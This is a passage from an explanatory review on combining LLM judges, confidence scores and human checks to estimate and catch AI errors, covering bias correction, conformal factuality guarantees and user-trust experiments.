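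Arawjo found in simulations that it is risky to skip the correction because a judge agrees closely with people, as some researchers do. For many measures of agreement on numerical grades, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for one system's style shows up as a significant difference. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result, even though the procedure included several judges, two human raters and a separate validation set.

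### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any correction could save when people check a random sample and give yes-or-no verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, they prove that no estimator that is correct on average can make $n$ human checks worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

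They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The judge can then at most double the value of each human check, however many answers it grades. One way to see why is that at least half of the answers such a judge rejects are actually right. In the example where the system and the judge are both 90% accurate, exactly half of the rejected answers are right, $\rho^2$ is 0.39, and 200 human checks combined with the judge's grades are about as informative as 330 human checks alone.

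High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human checks needed. If a system is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge will agree with people 82% of the time by chance, and its acceptance rate will match the system's accuracy. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with people's ($\rho = 0$), so it saves no checks.

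High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five. In the worst case, a judge that grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own will rank models in reverse order. This happens if every model answers correctly wherever the judge does. The models can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as wrong, so more accurate models get lower scores.

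In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues estimated the largest possible saving for several judges. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving increased somewhat when the judge reported a probability instead of a yes or no. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but not for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. All these models are old, but the theorem still applies to any new model that outperforms the available judges.

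A judge can save more expert checks if checking is easier than answering, for instance because it has the reference answer or can run a program. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on this saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. The limits also apply to people who are cheaper but less reliable than experts, such as crowdworkers. If crowdworkers are right less often than the model they check, their verdicts can at most double the value of the experts' checks.

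### Testing a judge with planted errors

A developer can rule out some poor judges before paying for human checks by planting errors in correct answers and seeing whether the scores fall. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, did this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google and their reference answers. A language model paraphrased each answer and then changed more and more of its facts, giving five versions per question and 500 in all. In an answer about American independence, the first change moved the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the last version had the colonies breaking free from Spain instead of Britain.

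A good metric should fall steadily as errors accumulate from one version to the next, so its correlation with the version number should be close to −1. The correlation was between −0.62 and −0.74 for six language models that scored the answers directly, and between −0.82 and −0.87 for three methods that first split the answers into claims. Llama 3.3 70B was used both ways, with a correlation of −0.74 as a direct judge and −0.83 as part of a claim-splitting method, so the advantage of splitting doesn't seem to come only from using different models.

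The test has its own weaknesses. The independence question was which country the United States won independence from, and the first four versions of the answer still say Britain. A judge that gave all four full marks for answering the question would have looked insensitive to the planted errors. For 20 questions, two evaluators compared the planted errors with errors written by a human expert. They mostly found both acceptable, but they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11).

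Since correlation ignores a constant bias, a developer still needs human verdicts on real answers to know how far to correct the metric.

### Choosing which answers to check

When people check a random sample of answers, much of their time goes to answers that the judge has already graded accurately. In the earlier example, the average difference between human and judge was −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 answers, and the difference on these averages −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10. On the other 2,000, it averages −0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.36. These figures give the same overall average and standard deviation as before.

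If people check 100 random answers from each group, the developer weights each group's average difference by its share of all answers:

$$0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times (-0.22) = -0.06.$$

The estimate is again 0.75, but the margin of error falls from 0.029 to 0.022. It would take about 350 purely random checks to make the correction this precise. The weights are needed because a plain average of the 200 differences would be −0.12, which would give an estimate of 0.69.

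Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, choose each item separately instead of using two groups. A language model labels every text and states its confidence. As human labels come in, a second program learns how large the model's errors tend to be at each level of confidence, and people are more likely to see a text if its expected error is large. If text $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of selection, the estimated average is

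$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\lambda j_i + (h_i - \lambda j_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right],$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labels the text and 0 otherwise. A text with a 5% chance of selection therefore counts 20 times if a person labels it, to represent similar texts that nobody checked.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on five estimates about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias in texts. With 500 human labels, their method was as precise as using human labels alone with 30% to 319% more of them. Choosing texts at random for human checking and combining those labels with GPT-4o's was equivalent to having between 17% fewer and 61% more human labels. Some of the new method's advantage may not come from how it chose texts, because it used the best $\lambda$ while the random method always used $\lambda = 1$. For the share of right-leaning articles,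 the two methods had almost the same gains, 64% for the new one and 61% for the random one.

Estimates from GPT-4o's labels alone were much less reliable. Their 90% intervals contained the value from the full set of human labels between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the estimate. The 0% was for attitudes to global warming, the topic of the three on which GPT-4o agreed with people most.

Most prediction-powered methods assume that the developer fixes the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings in which earlier human preferences influence which two models people compare next. Choosing checks by confidence works only if confidence helps predict the judge's errors. If a judge is most confident when it makes its worst mistakes, people will rarely see those mistakes, and each one they do see will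 get a very large weight. The estimate can then be less precise than one from the same number of random checks, and adjusting $\lambda$ won't necessarily fix that.

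## Deciding which answers a person must check

Human checks that measure a system's average accuracy leave most of its errors in place. A hospital or bank that acts on the answers also needs to catch the errors, so it wants people to check the answers most likely to be wrong. Usually, the system accepts every answer whose confidence score is at or above a set threshold and passes the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of answers the system accepts, and *risk* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

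In the earlier example of 100 answers, 48 of the 60 with a score of 0.9 are right, and 20 of the 40 with a score of 0.6 are right. Accepting everything gives 100% coverage and 32% risk. A threshold of 0.9 lowers coverage to 60% and risk to 20%, and half of the 40 answers that go to a person are wrong. No threshold that accepts any answers gets the risk below 20%, because the scores take only two values.

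A *risk–coverage curve* plots the risk at every possible coverage. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that preserves the order doesn't change it.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ if the system accepts it, a check costs $k$, and checking always catches an error. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Accepting is therefore cheaper than checking when

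$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{L}.$$

In the earlier example, an error wastes an hour and a check takes six minutes, so the threshold is 0.9. If an error wastes as much time as a thousand checks take, the threshold is 0.999.

Real checkers miss some errors. If they approve a share $f$ of wrong answers, checking has an expected cost of $k + (1-p)fL$, and the threshold becomes $1 - k/((1-f)L)$. The threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.83 if checkers approve 40% of wrong answers, because a check that misses errors is worth less.

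With uncalibrated scores, following the rule can take more time than checking every answer. In the example with 100 answers, applying a threshold of 0.9 to the original scores means accepting 60 answers, 12 of them wrong. Those errors waste 720 minutes and checking the other 40 answers takes 240, or 960 in total. Checking all 100 would take 600. Recalibration changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.5, both below the threshold, so a person checks every answer.

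### How much checking a threshold saves

An organisation can instead require the accepted answers, as a group, to reach a certain accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested this on 10,705 answers from a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a test in which a short passage contains the answer. A program compared the model's answers with reference answers and marked 81% correct.

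The researchers trained a small predictor on about 75,000 other graded answers. It uses the model's internal state at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They compared its estimates with the average token probability and the confidence the model stated in words.

| | Trained predictor | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
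| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | 85.5% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 62.1% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Coverage at 97% accuracy | 38.2% | 8.4% | 0% |

The model's stated confidence was the best calibrated of these scores, but it was useless for deciding which answers a person must check. It stayed close to the model's overall accuracy, so no threshold could separate a reliable group of answers. The trained predictor was underconfident and the worst calibrated, but it saved the most work because it ranked the answers well. Recalibration cut its calibration error to 0.006.

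At the 95% target, 43% of the answers that the predictor would pass to a person were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Checkers would therefore find more than twice as many errors per answer as in a random sample.

Accepted answers can meet an accuracy target as a group even when the least certain of them are much less reliable. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% raises coverage by 23 percentage points, but the published figures imply that only about 77% of the added answers are right. By the cost rule, accepting them makes sense only if an error costs less than about four checks. Of the answers added by lowering the target from 97% to 95%, about 92% are right, so the break-even point is about 12 checks.

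Alves and Vermeersch then applied the predictor to six other collections of questions, on which the model was right 65% of the time. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen using the new answers, the predictor could accept only 20.7% of answers while keeping them 95% accurate. A company can't notice such a drop if people check only the low-scoring answers, so the researchers recommend also checking some of the high-scoring ones.

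These results cover one small model, and the grading program may have rejected some right answers, which would make the thresholds stricter than necessary. The ranking was also better than usual. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers and keeping fewer than 400 of 1,000 answers overall. By comparison, Alves and Vermeersch's predictor kept about 73% of the right answers at the 95% target.

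The savings were smaller when language models graded students' work. Ferrer and colleagues had seven models decide whether students' answers met individual rubric items, then calculated how many of these verdicts a school could accept with an error rate of at most 10%. Using the confidence that the models stated, the averages were:

| Data set | Three smaller models | Four larger models |
|---|---|---|
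| RiceChem (long chemistry answers) | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Beetle (short answers on electronics) | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| SciEntsBank (short science answers) | 9.4% | 31.0% |

In the best case, teachers would still have to check 69% of the verdicts. Agreement among five runs was worse than stated confidence for deciding which verdicts to check, with coverage of 0.4% or less on every data set. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, so even requiring all five to agree would accept most of them, including many errors.

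Stated confidence and token probabilities also clustered near the top of the scale, with 86% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept most of these models' verdicts without human review, even though it may look cautious. Ferrer and colleagues advise setting the threshold separately for each model and scoring method.

### Checking claims instead of whole answers

A long answer can fall below a threshold because of a single doubtful sentence, and a person then has to check all of it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with four claims, three of them right. A score of 0.7 for the whole response doesn't show which claim to check. With separate scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.55, a person could check only the claim that scored 0.55.

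One method splits a response into claims, scores each one by combining a verification score with how often the claim appears in other responses to the same question, and then recalibrates the scores. Depending on a claim's score, a user can accept it, look for evidence or pass it to an expert.

For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the method had a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for response-level scores after temperature scaling. But its AUROC was only 0.62, compared with 0.77, so the better-calibrated scores were worse for deciding which answers to check first. On TruthfulQA, which includes common misconceptions, the method's calibration error was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for the scaled response-level scores and 0.112 for a method in which one model cross-examines another. GPT-4o often repeated a misconception confidently, and the claim scores reflected that confidence. For questions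 with false premises, Abbasli and colleagues recommend cross-examination or outside evidence.

### Conformal factuality

A threshold that reaches 95% accuracy on past answers may miss that target on new ones, even if the questions are similar. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, present a way to choose a threshold for claims with a mathematical guarantee. It adapts *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set limits on how often a system errs. The procedure has six steps:

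1. Collect $n$ questions of the kind the system will receive and have the model answer them. These are the calibration answers.
2. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
3. Have people label every claim as right or wrong.
4. For each answer $i$, find $r_i$, the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are right, and stay right at any higher threshold.
5. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat q$.
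6. Filter the claims in every new answer with the threshold $\hat q$ and merge those that remain into a shorter answer.

Suppose an answer has five claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the claims scored 0.70 and 0.40 are wrong. If the filter removes every claim at or below the threshold, then $r$, the lowest threshold that removes every wrong claim, is 0.70. Filtering at 0.70 also removes the correct claim scored 0.60. If the claim scored 0.95 had been wrong, $r$ would be 0.95 and no claims would remain. The method counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims.

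With 99 calibration answers and an error target of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest value of $r$. A new answer also has a value of $r$, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If all 100 questions come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its rank is therefore 90 or lower with probability 0.9, and in those cases filtering at $\hat q$ leaves only correct claims.

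In general, if no two values of $r$ are equal,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all remaining claims are right}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The error target $\alpha$ must be at least $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled answers, so a target of 10% needs at least nine labelled answers and a target of 1% needs at least 99. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or random, although with random scores the filter has to remove far more correct claims to meet the target.

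### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration answers and over new questions like those in the set, not the probability that one particular answer is right. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, the filter can meet the target by leaving no errors in 97.5% of the easy answers but only 60% of the hard ones, since 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.90.

The long-run success rate also depends on which 99 calibration answers are used to set the threshold. It varies from one set of 99 to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of three data sets and repeatedly split each set in half, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because the test halves were small.

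Empty answers can make the error rate look lower than it is for the user. If the filter leaves 20% of answers empty and 10% with an error, 12.5% of the non-empty answers contain an error. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, so removing a true warning about a drug doesn't count as an error. The guarantee depends on the labels too. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' labels from earlier studies, and they counted subjective claims as acceptable.

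Experiments with GPT-4 show how much content the filter removes. The model wrote five more answers to each question, and a claim's score was the number of those answers that contained it.

| Questions | Increase in answers without errors | Share of claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from FActScore | from about 25% to 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | about 15 points | about a quarter |
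| MATH (competition mathematics) | about 15 points | about 10% |

Most of the biography answers became shorter instead of disappearing. One response that listed four people called John Estes kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. A biography of the journalist Michael Valpy kept his career but lost his date and place of birth.

Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version for users who can tolerate some errors. It guarantees, for example, that in 90% of cases at least 80% of the remaining claims are right. Like Huang and colleagues' distributions, this combines a degree of correctness with its probability. In the experiments, however, allowing some errors preserved little extra content.

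### Reasoning chains and changing questions

Removing claims one by one can break a chain of reasoning. A solution might calculate a line's slope in two ways, set the results equal and solve for an unknown. If the filter removes the second calculation, the later steps may still be true, but a reader can't see how they were derived.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. A language model draws a graph of which steps depend on which others. The filter then considers only sets of steps that include everything their members depend on, and people's labels determine the threshold as before. On mathematics problems, the method met a 90% target under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the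 claims. The method can't guarantee that every graph is valid, though the graphs worked well enough in the tests. People also differ on whether a step follows from earlier ones, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need explaining to a student.

Other work addresses differences between questions. According to Rubin-Toles and colleagues, Cherian and colleagues (2024) lower the guaranteed level of correctness when necessary to keep an answer reasonably complete. A user might get a fuller answer with a 75% guarantee instead of a nearly empty one with a 90% guarantee. Liu and Wu (2024) provide guarantees for separate groups of questions.

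Separate guarantees for each group help when the mix of questions changes. In the example with easy and hard questions, the success rate falls from 90% to about 79% if the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 50%. Separate thresholds that achieve 90% in each group would keep the overall rate at 90%. But each group needs its own labelled answers, and the proof doesn't cover new kinds of questions outside the groups.

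### Whether users can judge answers themselves

People who use a chatbot at home usually have no such filter and decide for themselves what to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They mostly looked for information online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods.

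A chatbot's explanations are a poor guide to what needs checking. Steyvers and colleagues had people read models' answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, which participants did not see.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose or fell with the wording. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence. Participants' estimates there were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Across those experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time,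 compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

Users can also interpret a displayed number differently. In interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found that some read a confidence percentage as the probability that the response was right, others as the share of the response that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, which would be a reason not to check it again. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

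Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each read one chatbot conversation about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and the display showed high or low confidence, sources, both or neither. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Displaying high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Right answers got 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so displayed confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

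After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of confidence display no longer had a significant effect on their trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one.

The experiment doesn't show that confidence displays are useless. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so the displays gave no information about whether an answer was correct. Participants also saw only one conversation and could not learn how reliable the scores were. They rated the answer but did not have to decide whether to check it.

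### Information about past performance

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated use of an AI with feedback. In the study, 272 people predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Everyone practised on ten cases and then judged 40, learning after each whether they had been right. The AI was a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, rather than a language model. It was right on 80% of the cases.

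| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the groups that saw accuracy on similar cases or the AI's confidence did significantly better than people without AI. But this doesn't establish that accuracy on similar cases is more useful than overall accuracy, because the groups shown each differed by 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 1.7. The improvement over having no AI was also small, at one or two more correct predictions out of 40.

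The result makes sense because overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to reject, whereas scores for individual cases can help if they are informative. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that four had misleadingly high scores and four had appropriately low ones. People who saw the scores with the predictions were more likely to accept the high-scoring errors, and less likely to accept the low-scoring ones, than people who saw only the predictions.

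Telling people a system's overall accuracy may not persuade them to rely on it, even when it performs better than they do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy was 37.0% before they saw its answer and 49.8% afterwards. Explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, which was 48.8%.

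More information can also improve people's results without improving their judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied AI advice based on several kinds of data. When participants saw separate advice for each kind of data, with explanations, the share of cases in which they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was right in 75% of cases, someone who always followed it would have done even better.

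### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People check an answer when they doubt it, and AI advice may reduce that doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

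In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants could earn or lose money depending on their answers. Among the rest, access to AI lowered the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised these participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Since participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some must have accepted wrong advice on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

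Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second of these three experiments, every question came with a reminder of this rule. The table shows that experiment's results for the participants with money at stake.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 16% |
| Declined | 41% | 8% |
| Wrong | 32% | 76% |
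| Average result for six questions | −3 cents | −36 cents |

Payments made people more careful. Participants with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, consulted the AI less often and gave more right answers. But they would have done far better by declining every question. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Sensible delegation could explain why participants declined less often. Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone whose past experience with AI was good could reasonably expect its answers about films to be right, and so decline less often. The experiments show that people did not recognise this AI's errors, and that a fluent answer was enough to remove most of their doubt. They didn't measure how often people would wrongly accept answers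 from a system that is usually right.

### Getting an independent judgment

These findings also matter to organisations that pass doubtful answers to a person, who may simply approve what the AI wrote. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different ways to help people check facts, using only cases in which an AI fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or less. Showing people the AI's judgment made them more accurate when the judgment was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not rise. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly. On cases it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without any, which was not a significant difference.

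Another option is to have the person judge the question before seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgments gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. The paper attributes this to people having to tell right advice from wrong to use it well, a step that combining independent judgments avoids.

An expert can then check only the questions on which a person and an AI disagree. Suppose the person is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of the questions, and 97% of those shared answers are right. If the expert checks only the other 26%, 2% of all answers are both wrong and unchecked. That figure would be higher if the person and the AI shared the same misconceptions, or if the person had seen the AI's answer first.
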